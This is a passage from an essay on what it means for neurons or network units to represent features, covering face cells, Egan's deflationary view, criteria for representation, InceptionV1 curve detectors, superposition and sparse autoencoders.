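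3. Say how that explanation succeeds, if it does.
4. Work out what properties the representations must have for it to succeed in that way.

An attribution can pass the third step and still be uninformative. The reflex camera tilts up whenever the face unit's output is high. Saying that the unit represents a face explains the tilt, but only because faces reliably cause high outputs and high outputs drive the motor. The fourth step then yields only those two properties, and a doorbell's wire has the equivalent of both.

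Poldrack applies the procedure to a primate's ability to recognise and name an object. His explanation is that early visual areas represent simple features such as edges, and later areas represent more complex features built from them. He thinks this succeeds because visible things are made of parts, which have parts of their own.

For the fourth step, Poldrack starts with reliable response, but he considers this too weak because beta cells also respond reliably. He adds that representations must match the structure of the visual world, be able to work without their usual stimulus, and be capable of error. To show that cells can work without their usual stimulus, he cites an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on chosen cells in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as though it had seen something. The objection to the case of the patient who saw an illusory face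 when current was applied also applies here, since a battery can ring a doorbell when nobody is at the door. Most of Poldrack's case therefore depends on the match in structure.

### Predicting cells from trained networks

Much of Poldrack's evidence comes from convolutional networks, which process pictures in a similar series of stages. These networks improved quickly. A leading network from 2014 gave his picture of a cat in a hat a 19 per cent probability of showing a Siamese cat and 10 per cent of showing a bath towel, while a commercial tool in 2019 labelled it "cat" with 99.5 per cent probability.

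A network could label pictures well without working like a brain, so Yamins and DiCarlo's comparisons are more relevant. Their group trained many networks to label objects, using different arrangements of layers, and chose the one that did best. For each cell in a monkey's visual cortex, they then fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activity to the cell's responses to some pictures, and tested it on others. A cell's response to the same picture varies slightly each time, which no model of the picture could predict, so they scored the predictions only against the part of the response that repeats.

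In the group's best-known paper, from 2014, the network's top layer predicted about 48.5 per cent of the repeatable variation at sites in the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as earlier models. Poldrack reports that when the researchers compared which pictures produced similar patterns of activity, the network explained nearly all the variation that any model could.

Later comparisons are less encouraging than the early results, which suggested that networks would become better models of the cortex as they got better at labelling. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that, among newer networks, the more accurate ones predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex less well. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks and found that making them larger kept improving their match with behaviour, while their match with brain activity levelled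 off. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues found that networks with quite different designs and training goals predicted human brain scans about equally well.

If very different networks predict the same brain activity, a good prediction can't show which network's features the brain represents. The method also doesn't match individual units to individual cells, since each prediction uses a weighted sum of many units. The comparisons are good evidence that networks and the visual cortex extract much of the same information in a similar order. The synthetic images that drove V4 sites beyond their usual range strengthen that evidence. But the comparisons are much weaker evidence that a particular cell represents the feature a particular unit is named after.

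### Too many images to memorise

Poldrack also argues that no system could behave intelligently in the world without representations. One greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, and two pixels have 65,536 combinations. The number of possible pictures the size of his cat photograph has about 3.7 million digits. A system that learned the right response to each picture separately would see only a tiny fraction of them and would have no basis for responding to a new one.

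Networks with only tens of millions of weights label new pictures well. Poldrack attributes this to their structure, which suits regularities in the world, such as the fact that a cat is still the same cat when its picture is rotated by three degrees and moved down three pixels. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 light receptors, would face far too many combinations of inputs to learn one by one. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain states that reflect the structure of the world, and that these states are representations.

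He is right that memorising can't work, but a system can avoid it by ignoring most differences between its inputs. The edge filter from the first section looks at nine pixels, which can form about 4,700 billion billion patterns. Its nine weights turn each pattern into a whole number between −765 and 765. This simplification suits a world full of edges, but a critic can accept all this and still say that the filter only reacts to edges, since a beta cell also ignores almost everything about the blood except its sugar.

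The match may also belong to the network as a whole. All the units that share a filter use the same nine weights, which suits a world where edges look much the same wherever they appear. The network's design reflects that fact without any unit representing it. And even if some units must reflect the world's structure, the argument doesn't establish which features they reflect. A network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape can both label ordinary photographs well. Experiments on a particular unit are still needed to determine whether it represents faces.

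### Egan's gloss

One could keep nearly all of Poldrack's explanation and drop the word "represent". Frances Egan thinks this is true of cognitive neuroscience in general. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her argument in order to answer it. She holds that three things are enough to explain how a system succeeds at a task, and why it sometimes fails:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes;
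- the steps and structures that compute it; and
- the reliable correlations between the mechanism's states and features of its normal environment.

Egan calls these the "theory proper". For her, saying what a state represents is a "gloss", which helps readers see how the theory bears on what they wanted to know.

Her example is the edge detector proposed by David Marr, a pioneer of computational theories of vision. It computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which means it blurs the image slightly and then measures how abruptly the slope of the brightness changes. Along a single row of pixels, the blur can be computed by adding half of each pixel's brightness to a quarter of each neighbour's. The change in slope at a pixel is then the sum of its two neighbours' blurred values minus twice its own.

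| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| After blurring | 20 | 20 | 70 | 170 | 220 | 220 |
| Neighbours minus twice the pixel | 0 | 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 | 0 |

The result changes from positive to negative between pixels 3 and 4, where dark meets light. Egan points out that a mechanism would still compute the same function in conditions where we would describe its content differently. In a world where almost every sharp change in brightness came from a shadow, we might say that Marr's detector represented shadows, but its arithmetic would be the same. So she thinks that the arithmetic determines what kind of state the detector is, and that "edge" is our description of it.

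She would say the same about a face cell. A scientist could describe its content as a face, a face-like shape or two dots above a curved line, and chooses "face" because readers are interested in how people recognise faces.

Egan accepts that the states themselves exist. Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that, on her view, the brain really transforms vehicles, which a "realization function" picks out by mapping physical states onto the steps of a computation. But deciding what counts as a vehicle is difficult too. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace complains that researchers define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, chemical processes or patterns of activity. If scientists' interests influence that choice as they influence the choice of content, vehicles have much the same status as content.

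Egan's third item also brings back some of what she wants to leave out. The face unit's output correlates with faces, but probably also with collars, hair and indoor lighting. To explain why the network labels faces correctly, we have to mention the correlation with faces and can't substitute the one with collars. Egan can rightly reply that we chose to ask about faces, but once we have asked, our preferences don't determine which correlation answers the question.

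### Chang and Tsao's face cells

Heemskerk accepts two conditions that Egan sets for content to be part of the theory proper. First, scientists must identify states by their content, so that a change in content would change the system itself. Second, a natural relation between the state and the world, rather than the scientist's wish to communicate, must determine the content. He argues that a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions.

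Chang and Tsao wanted to know how face cells in macaques distinguish one face from another. They marked landmarks, such as the eyes and hairline, on 200 photographs of faces. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the landmarks to 25 numbers that captured most of the variation in shape. Changing the first number, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. After warping the faces to a common shape, they used another 25 numbers to describe "appearance", the remaining variation in features such as skin colour and texture.

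They used these 50 numbers to generate 2,000 new faces and recorded how 205 cells responded to them. For each cell, they averaged the faces, giving more weight to those that made it fire more. This average gives the cell's axis, the direction in the space of faces along which its firing changes. To predict the cell's response to a new face, they multiplied each of the face's numbers by the corresponding number in the axis and added up the results (the dot product).

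In a smaller version, four numbers describe each face, two for shape and two for appearance. Cell A has the axis (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and cell B has (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6).

| Face | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 3) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |
| (0.5, 3, 0, 3) | 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |
| (2, 1, 2, 3) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 |

Cell A gives the same response to the first two faces although their shapes differ, because the differences cancel along its axis. Such a cell therefore can't be a detector for one particular person, but many cells with different axes could together identify a face. Chang and Tsao used the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces the monkeys were seeing, and the reconstructions looked very similar to the originals.

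Most cells in the middle face patches responded mainly to shape, and most in a patch further along the pathway responded mainly to appearance, although both kinds of cell occurred in both places. On average, a cell's firing depended on about six of the 50 numbers.

### Whether the reply meets Egan's conditions

On the first condition, Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product. Chang and Tsao tell them apart by their content, since one kind is about shape and the other about appearance.

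But cells A and B don't compute the same function in the ordinary mathematical sense. Their axes differ, so they give different outputs for the same face, and Egan could use this difference in axes to tell them apart. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that if we didn't know which properties of faces the numbers in an axis went with, the numbers would be arbitrary and we couldn't explain how the monkey recognises anyone. He is right that we need to know this. But the connection between those numbers and the faces is a correlation between a cell's activity and its environment, which Egan already includes in her third item.

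Heemskerk also has to show that changing the content would change the system. He imagines that all faces become flat like a mannequin's and each gives off its own sound. The shape cells come to respond to these sounds. The monkey would then either be unable to recognise faces or have to use a different method. That seems right, but he has changed the cells' inputs along with their content. Egan was worried about cases like the world of shadows, where the content seems to change while the inputs and the arithmetic stay the same.

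His answer on the second condition is more persuasive. He proposes that a cell's content is limited by what its inputs can distinguish and what later areas can read, regardless of what the scientist finds interesting. For example, a cell might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but connect only to cells that respond in the same way to any rate of 50 or more. An experimenter could tell the colours apart from the recording, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so we shouldn't say that the cell represents the difference between green and blue for the brain.

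Heemskerk concedes that Chang and Tsao didn't test this limit. They showed what researchers could read from the cells and suggested that the brain reads them in the same way. Shi and colleagues later found that face cells switch codes about a tenth of a second after a picture appears. This makes the suggestion harder to assess, because a later brain area would have to read the right code at the right time. Heemskerk doesn't discuss another limitation, which is that the study measured shape by the positions of landmarks in flat pictures. It therefore can't show whether a cell represents the shape of a head or the arrangement of marks in an image.

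The reply therefore doesn't clearly meet the first condition, and it meets the second only if the hypothesis about what the brain reads is right. Even then, it wouldn't support the usual description of these cells as representations of faces. Heemskerk and Egan agree that this description is only a gloss. Heemskerk's reason is that Chang and Tsao give "shape" a precise technical meaning but leave "face" as an everyday word.

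### Four criteria for a neural representation

Many neuroscientists are unsure which findings count as evidence that a cell represents something. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the findings into four kinds. A neural response is

- sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response;
- specific to the feature if most changes in the response go with changes in the feature;
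- invariant to other features if changing them makes no difference while the first feature stays fixed; and
- functional if the rest of the brain uses it.

Sensitivity is the information the response carries about the feature, divided by the uncertainty about the feature beforehand. The face unit's response carries 0.27 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a face, and the uncertainty beforehand is 0.47 bits, so its sensitivity is about 0.57. Specificity is the same information divided by the uncertainty about the response. The unit fires on 13.5 per cent of photographs, so the uncertainty about its response is 0.57 bits and its specificity is about 0.47. A perfect score on either measure would be 1.

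The scores depend on which features the researcher includes. Pohl and colleagues imagine testing for a response to ripeness with apples that are red when ripe and green when not. A cell that responds to redness will seem sensitive to ripeness until someone tries apples that stay green when they ripen. Similarly, a researcher who hadn't thought of pale ovals would miss that the face unit isn't invariant to them.

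Papers differ on the fourth criterion, that a response be functional. For Pohl and colleagues, a functional response makes information available to other processes in the brain. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) uses the same four names but calls a response functional if it causes behaviour. It also notes that researchers often have only correlations, so they may check whether behaviour varies with the response without changing the response themselves. An area that only monitors what the animal is doing could show the same relationship without causing the behaviour.

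### The causal mediator

John Krakauer and William Ramsey object that meeting these criteria doesn't show that a state is a representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate how much representations help to explain and predict, because we could explain and predict just as much by treating the state as a causal mediator. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computations use the state.

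The reflex camera shows why the objection matters. Its face unit could be highly sensitive and specific to faces, and invariant to their size and position, and its output causes the tilt. The unit could therefore do very well on all four criteria and still be a relay. If we know that faces produce high outputs and high outputs produce a tilt, adding that the unit represents a face gives us no new prediction.

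Pohl and colleagues could fairly answer that they meant to organise the evidence neuroscientists already use, not to say how much of it is enough. If so, a list of good scores doesn't settle whether a cell represents anything. A scientist who says that people recognise faces because certain cells represent faces may have done little more than name the cells involved.

### Inferring states nobody has observed

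In *Evidence for Representation*, Kenneth Aizawa argues that Pohl and colleagues overlook another kind of evidence. Their first three criteria concern what a response varies with, but scientists often infer that something exists because it would explain what they have observed, which Aizawa calls abduction. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve impulses. They measured electric currents through the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre and explained them partly by supposing that the membrane contained gates that opened and closed, although nobody could observe the gates at the time.

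His example of an inferred representation is Edward Tolman's cognitive map. In 1948, after many studies of rats in mazes, Tolman proposed that the rats had something like a map in their heads, because that would explain how they found their way. He inferred this from their behaviour, without recordings from cells. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat, and these recordings gave researchers somewhere to look for the map.

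Aizawa gives a good reason not to dismiss representations just because nobody can see them. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner dismissed them, arguing that psychologists invent whatever inner ideas they need to explain what someone says. But Aizawa's reply doesn't show that representations explain behaviour better than causal mediators do. He says that abduction, as he understands it, doesn't tell us how to choose between rival explanations, so if both a representation and a mediator would explain the camera's tilt, abduction supports both.

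The reply is stronger for behaviour that a simple relay couldn't produce. A rat that takes a sensible new route when the one it learned is blocked needs more than a chain from stimulus to movement. The memory camera's return to an empty chair supports a similar inference, since something inside it must have kept the direction after the person left.

Recording from cells doesn't remove the need for this kind of inference. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini have argued that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate representations, and that this should settle whether representations exist. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that an electrode may let a scientist observe a cell's electrical activity, but not that the activity is a representation. To establish that, the scientist needs a theory of what representations are and evidence that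 the activity fits it. Hubel and Wiesel could hear their cell fire when the edge of a slide crossed its receptive field, but they would have needed such a theory and evidence to conclude that the firing represented the edge.

### Explaining without a definition

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, proposes asking what scientists can do once they think of part of the brain as representing something. Richmond thinks philosophers have asked the wrong question. They assume that an explanation that mentions representations works by attributing a special property to part of the brain, so they try to define that property.

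He answers that it lets them use the structure of the world as a model of the brain. If you found a strange computer on a beach, you might work out how it operates by treating its electrical signals as ones and zeros and its circuits as logical operations. You could then predict what a circuit would do without measuring every voltage. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. They treated its parts as representing those movements, which let them use astronomy to work out what the gears did.

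A brain scientist can do the same with face recognition. In the world, only some arrangements of edges and shapes belong to faces. If the brain starts with signals that correspond to edges and ends with signals that correspond to faces, the relation between edges and faces in the world is a rough model of the steps in between. The model works best if those steps also correspond to things in the world, such as shapes and the distances between them.

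This explains why calling a response a mistake can be useful. A model based on faces won't fit every response, because people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Researchers can mark such a response as a misrepresentation and set it aside, much as a mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect when it differs from the standard form. They can also study it, if a pattern of errors reveals something about the mechanism. Richmond thinks it then matters much less whether the response is really an error.

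He interprets the dispute over the fusiform face area in the same way. People who say the area represents only faces are claiming that we can model what it does using facts about faces alone. If the area also helps car experts recognise cars, we need a model that covers more than faces. Researchers can make progress on this dispute without agreeing on what a representation is.

Models that treat cells as representing features can also explain less than other models do. Scientists who study the motor cortex disagree over whether to describe its cells as representing things like the direction of a movement, or to describe how the activity of the whole population changes over time. Poldrack, who defends representations in vision, says the second approach has taught us more about movement.

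Richmond's proposal describes much of what scientists do, but it doesn't settle whether the face unit stands for a face. One can model a thermostat in terms of the room's temperature whether or not its metal strip represents anything. Richmond accepts this and says that his account would be hopeless as a definition. He also says that different questions about the same system may call for different models, so finding it useful to describe an edge cell in terms of edges doesn't show that the cell does more than react.

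Describing cells in this way may obscure why they fire. Chirimuuta argues in *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) that calling a cell's activity a representation of an edge or a face gives neuroscientists a convenient justification for focusing on the distant object and ignoring the causes between it and the cell. This simplification is often sensible, but those causes largely explain why a face cell fires in response to a socket.

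### The face unit and the wall socket

We can compare the two kinds of explanation when a face unit in the network that only labels pictures fires at a photograph of a wall socket.

| | Representational explanation | Causal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why the unit fires | The socket looks enough like a face for the unit to signal one | The weights turn two dark holes in a pale surround into a high output |
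| What happens next | Later layers receive a false report of a face | The high output raises the score for "face" |
| Why the unit responds this way | Training made it useful for recognising faces | Training changed the weights in ways that reduced the penalty |
| Whether the firing is an error | Yes, if the unit represents faces | The calculation went as the weights determine |

No test on this network would show which column is right. On either account, painting over the holes in a photograph should lower the output, and silencing the unit should lower the score for "face". Further training on labelled sockets could reduce the unit's response to them, or leave that response unchanged and have a later layer cancel its effect. The last row is a real difference, but only in how to describe the firing.

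The representational explanation is shorter, which can be useful. Someone who knows only that the unit responds to faces can guess how it will respond to thousands of new photographs without calculating its activation for each one. But those guesses don't require the further claim that the unit represents faces, and "responds to pale ovals with two dark spots" would give better guesses about electrical sockets.

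The representational explanation is more useful for the rebuilt memory camera, whose face unit stays active after a face has left the view. Suppose the camera sees the socket, turns away, and turns back to it when a microphone picks up a voice. A researcher who has measured only this much could explain the behaviour causally, by saying that the unit's activity lasts for a while and combines with a voice to drive the motor. Another researcher might say that the camera uses the activity as a stand-in for a person. Each researcher can then predict the results of tests that nobody has run.

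| New test after the camera has turned away from the socket | Expected from the measured causes alone | Expected if the activity stands in for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A voice comes from the microphone | The camera turns back | The camera turns back |
| The door opens and closes, then a voice comes | The camera turns back to the socket | The camera doesn't turn back to the socket, because the person may have left |
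| Footsteps move to the left, then a voice comes | The camera turns back to the socket | The camera turns to the left of the socket |

These predictions separate the two explanations, and the representational one could easily fail. If the footsteps made no difference, that would count against the claim that the activity stands in for a person who can move about.

Krakauer and Ramsey could rightly object that the comparison is unfair, because a fuller causal explanation would include whatever connects the door and the footsteps to the unit. Anyone who had the whole wiring diagram and all the weights could predict every result in the table without mentioning a person. So for an artificial network, the representational explanation can predict better than a causal one only if the causal one is incomplete.

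Nobody has a complete causal explanation of a brain, though, so an idea that leads researchers to the right new test is valuable in studying brains. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about computation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The fuller causal explanation of the camera also describes a state that persists in a person's absence, changes with signs of where the person has gone, and guides the camera. People who accept that explanation agree about what the camera will do, even if some of them call the state a mere mediator.

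The footsteps would also help to decide what the activity stands for. A pattern of holes on a wall doesn't move, so if the camera looks for the socket further along after hearing footsteps, "person" explains its behaviour better than "two dark holes in a pale surround", even though no one was there.

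## Whether a single unit is the right thing to interpret

Every test so far has focused on interpreting the face unit, because networks come divided into units, which makes units easy to study. But training doesn't require a network to keep its information about faces in one unit. If the invented network spread that information over forty units, a researcher could measure one of them perfectly and still misdescribe how the network processes faces.

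### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough case for interpreting single units concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each seems to respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose these units as an intermediate test case, because almost everyone accepts that first-layer units detect edges, but many researchers doubt that later units detect ears or faces.

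Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, separate four claims that people tend to run together when they say that these units detect curves:

- curves make the units fire, rather than something that usually comes with curves;
- the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures;
- nothing unrelated to curves makes them fire much; and
- together they cover every orientation.

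Researchers first synthesised images to make each unit fire as strongly as possible. The images always contained curves, even when the researchers optimised for variety. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations for this network are a poor guide to how it processes photographs, so the other evidence matters more.

Much of that evidence concerns unit 379, which fires in only 11 per cent of cases. Many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks, but Cammarata and colleagues found that it was responding to the curves in the pictures. They multiplied the output of each unit in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 379. Apart from a constant, these products add up to unit 379's value before the threshold, so they show exactly how much each earlier unit contributed.

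Without seeing the unit's outputs, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images with no curve. When the unit fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong firings are so rare that most of the images he would have called curves produced a weak output or none. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also weighted each firing by its strength, since a strong output generally has more effect on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's output.

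They attribute the rest mostly to labelling errors and noise. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was starting to see afterimages, and tracing the contributions often revealed faint curves he had missed. This explanation may be right, but the tracing draws each contributing unit as the pattern that excites it. Many of those patterns are themselves lines and curves, so the method could make an ambiguous image look more curved than it is.

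Drawn shapes give a cleaner test. Some simple drawings of curves produced outputs up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and changing the colour made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the experimenters rounded off the corner. We would expect this of a curve detector but not of a unit that responds to any shape at the right orientation. But a barely visible change to a drawing could shift the output by several standard deviations. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started.

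These tests show in detail what the units respond to, but they give less evidence about which feature a response would stand for. One unit in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other orientations, until photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Someone who had tested it only with flat drawings would probably still have called it a curve detector.

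### Reading the weights and rewriting them

Olah and colleagues also examined how the network builds and uses the curve units. An early curve unit connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence of short curves along a longer one. The weights from early units with the opposite orientation are negative. Units in the next layer that take input from the curve units respond to things such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

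These outgoing connections are some evidence that the network uses the curve units, but changing a unit's activity is a more direct test. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports one such test on a different detector. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

The last line of evidence is a hand-written replacement for the trained curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used a program to set the weights of an artificial version with hundreds of units over five layers. It builds lines from edges, and curves from lines and smaller curves. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, it has about 50,000 weights, which were chosen without looking at the original ones. The hand-written units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did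 across a range of sizes and orientations, but they handled colours and textures less well.

This is strong evidence that the team understood how the network computes the response. Noticing a correlation with curves would not have been enough to write the program. The program answers the question of causal explanation almost completely, without needing the word "represent". One could test separately whether later layers would work as well with the copy, by putting it in place of the original units and checking the network's labels.

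None of this evidence shows that a curve unit stands in for a curve. The unit stops responding when the image disappears, and it may only pass a signal to the circle units. The case is stronger for the whole family of curve units, for the same reason it was for the edge units that feed the bend stage, but only if later units rely on relations between the orientations.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

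The ten curve units leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other units, each of which responds to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps. So even in this family, some curves have no unit that responds only to curves at their orientation.

Elsewhere in InceptionV1, one unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. They call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. The curve units are in these early layers, where single units are easiest to interpret.

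"Cat face, cat leg or car front" accurately describes what the unit responds to, even though adding each cause to the list might look like a way to excuse every false alarm. But the network can distinguish cats from cars, and it can't do that from this unit alone. Units with several meanings also make the weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight applies to all 25 possible combinations of meanings.

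The network sometimes mixes features that an earlier layer had separated. One layer contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, which means storing more features than there are units. They think it saves units, and that it works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

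### Three features in two units

Suppose two units have to carry information about three features, A, B and C, in a part of the network where outputs can be negative.

| Feature present | First unit | Second unit | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The first unit outputs −0.5 for both B and C, so nobody could tell them apart from that unit. The pair can, because the second unit is positive for one and negative for the other. A later unit could detect B by calculating

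sum for B = −0.5 × first unit + 0.87 × second unit

and setting negative results to zero. Only B gives a positive result. This sum is a direction, a weighted combination of units' activities treated as one quantity, and A and C have directions of their own.

The method depends on the features rarely occurring together. If B and C are both present, the outputs add up to −1 and 0, and the sums for B and C are 0.5 each, so the network can still detect both at half strength. If all three are present, the outputs cancel to 0 and 0, the same as for an empty picture.

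A researcher who studied only the first unit would probably call it the A unit, because two standard methods would support that label. The images that excited the unit most would all contain A. Silencing it would make A undetectable but would lower the sums for B and C only from 1 to about 0.76, which is still above zero. However, the unit also contributes to the sums for B and C.

A layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has units, but the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of units. Because these directions overlap so little, many features can share the same units without interfering much.

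### Searching for directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes in the activity of one layer and turns it into a code, a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero. It then multiplies each number in the code by a direction and adds the results to rebuild the original activity. Training reduces

squared error of the rebuilt activity + penalty × sum of the numbers in the code,

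where the numbers in the code cannot be negative. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed count of numbers to be above zero.

The penalty matters because the same activity usually has many exact codes. In the two-unit example, the activity for A is (1, 0). One can rebuild it from A's direction alone, or from twice A's direction plus B's and C's, since B's and C's together contribute (−1, 0). The amounts add up to 1 in the first code and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which matches what is in the picture.

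The idea comes from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program describe natural images with as few active elements as possible. The resulting elements closely resembled the receptive fields of the edge cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes training sparse autoencoders on that network's early layers. They recovered the known curve detectors and found additional ones in the gaps between orientations. At least some units that nobody had been able to interpret contributed to them. This is good evidence for interpreting directions, because the method found detectors that the earlier study of single units had only partly accounted for.

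### How stable, complete and effective the directions are

If a sparse autoencoder finds the directions a network uses, training it again should give the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity from a language model, changing only the random starting weights. In one comparison of autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each, different runs shared only about 30 per cent of them. The same year, Thomas Fel and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders for vision networks could also produce sharply different directions when trained on similar sets of images.

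The number of directions a researcher asks for also affects which ones are found. Patrick Leask and colleagues compared smaller and larger sparse autoencoders in 2025. The larger ones found some directions with information that the smaller ones had missed. Other directions could be broken down into simpler ones. For instance, a direction for Einstein could be rebuilt from directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Asking for more directions may therefore produce a more complete list without necessarily making its entries more basic.

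How complete a list of directions needs to be depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually degraded the activity of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and measured how well simple decoders could still use it. The decoders classified pictures and divided them into regions almost as well as before until the degraded activity accounted for only about 80 per cent of the variance in the original. Estimating depth needed about 90 per cent. A set of directions that rebuilds 80 per cent of the activity might therefore explain classification well and still omit much of the network's information about distance. Half of what Lampinen and colleagues' small network did depended on about 5 per cent of the variance, so even a set that rebuilds most of the activity could miss much of what a network does.

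A direction can also have a clear label without having much effect on the network's output. Sonia Joseph and colleagues tested the image half of CLIP in 2025 and found that only 10 to 15 per cent of its units, and of the directions from sparse autoencoders, gave precise control over the output. There were many more directions than units, so the directions still added thousands of ways to steer the network. In another 2025 study, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting directions scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Some of the order in the directions must therefore come from the data or the method, so a clear label is weak evidence that the network learned to compute anything.

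### One curve or many directions

Fel and colleagues blame some of these problems on the assumption that each concept has a single direction. A curve, for example, can have any orientation from 0 to 360 degrees. A method that gives each concept one direction has to divide this circle into segments, and there may be no natural boundaries between them.

Their alternative groups directions into blocks. A block's total strength indicates whether something is present, and the balance within the block indicates which version. They first tested this on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes. The blocks accounted for 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder accounted for about 53 per cent. This test favours blocks, because the data had the structure the method assumes.

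The result for InceptionV1 is more informative, because nobody built that network to suit the method. A single block was active for curves at every orientation, and as a drawn curve turned through a full circle, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into components that go round once, twice, three times and so on for each full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The first distinguishes a curve from the same curve turned upside down, but the second does not, because it returns to the same place after half a turn, as the arrow built from four edge units did. Fel and colleagues suggest that curve units with similar activity for opposite orientations are responding to this second component.

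On this view, the ten units and Gorton's extra directions each capture part of one continuous structure. In DINOv3, too, the average block used only about three dimensions, even when it could have used 16. But the shape of the loop describes the activity and doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses it. To show that, a researcher has to move the activity along the loop and check whether later units respond as if the curve in the image had turned. Fel and colleagues report that moving along structures of this kind gives interpretable control over the pictures that another network, SDXL, generates.

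### What is represented, and by which part

Researchers often use "feature" both for a curve and for the direction that responds to it. Iwan Williams argued in 2024 that this confuses the content of a representation with its vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish two questions. One is what a network represents, for example whether a language model represents causes in the world or only patterns among words. The other is which part of the network does the representing, which could be a unit, a direction or a larger pattern.

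Some of the disagreements between sparse autoencoders are less alarming if we separate what information a network has from which directions carry it. One run might produce a single direction for dog heads, and another might produce separate directions for heads facing left and heads facing right. The runs disagree about the directions, but both imply that the network has information about dog heads. InceptionV1 keeps left-facing and right-facing heads apart over three layers, with each pathway inhibiting the other, and then combines them in units that respond to either.

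Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether one wants to control its output, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This leads to pluralism about vehicles, the view that a unit, a direction and a pattern over a whole layer can each carry a representation in different explanations.

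Pluralism explains the dog heads well. It is less helpful with Paulo and Belrose's result, because their runs had the same settings and, presumably, the same purpose. A pluralist could still say that each run gives a useful description, but would have to test that claim for each set of directions. Such tests matter because the theorem by Sutter and others shows that a researcher with enough freedom to recombine units can find almost any algorithm in a network.

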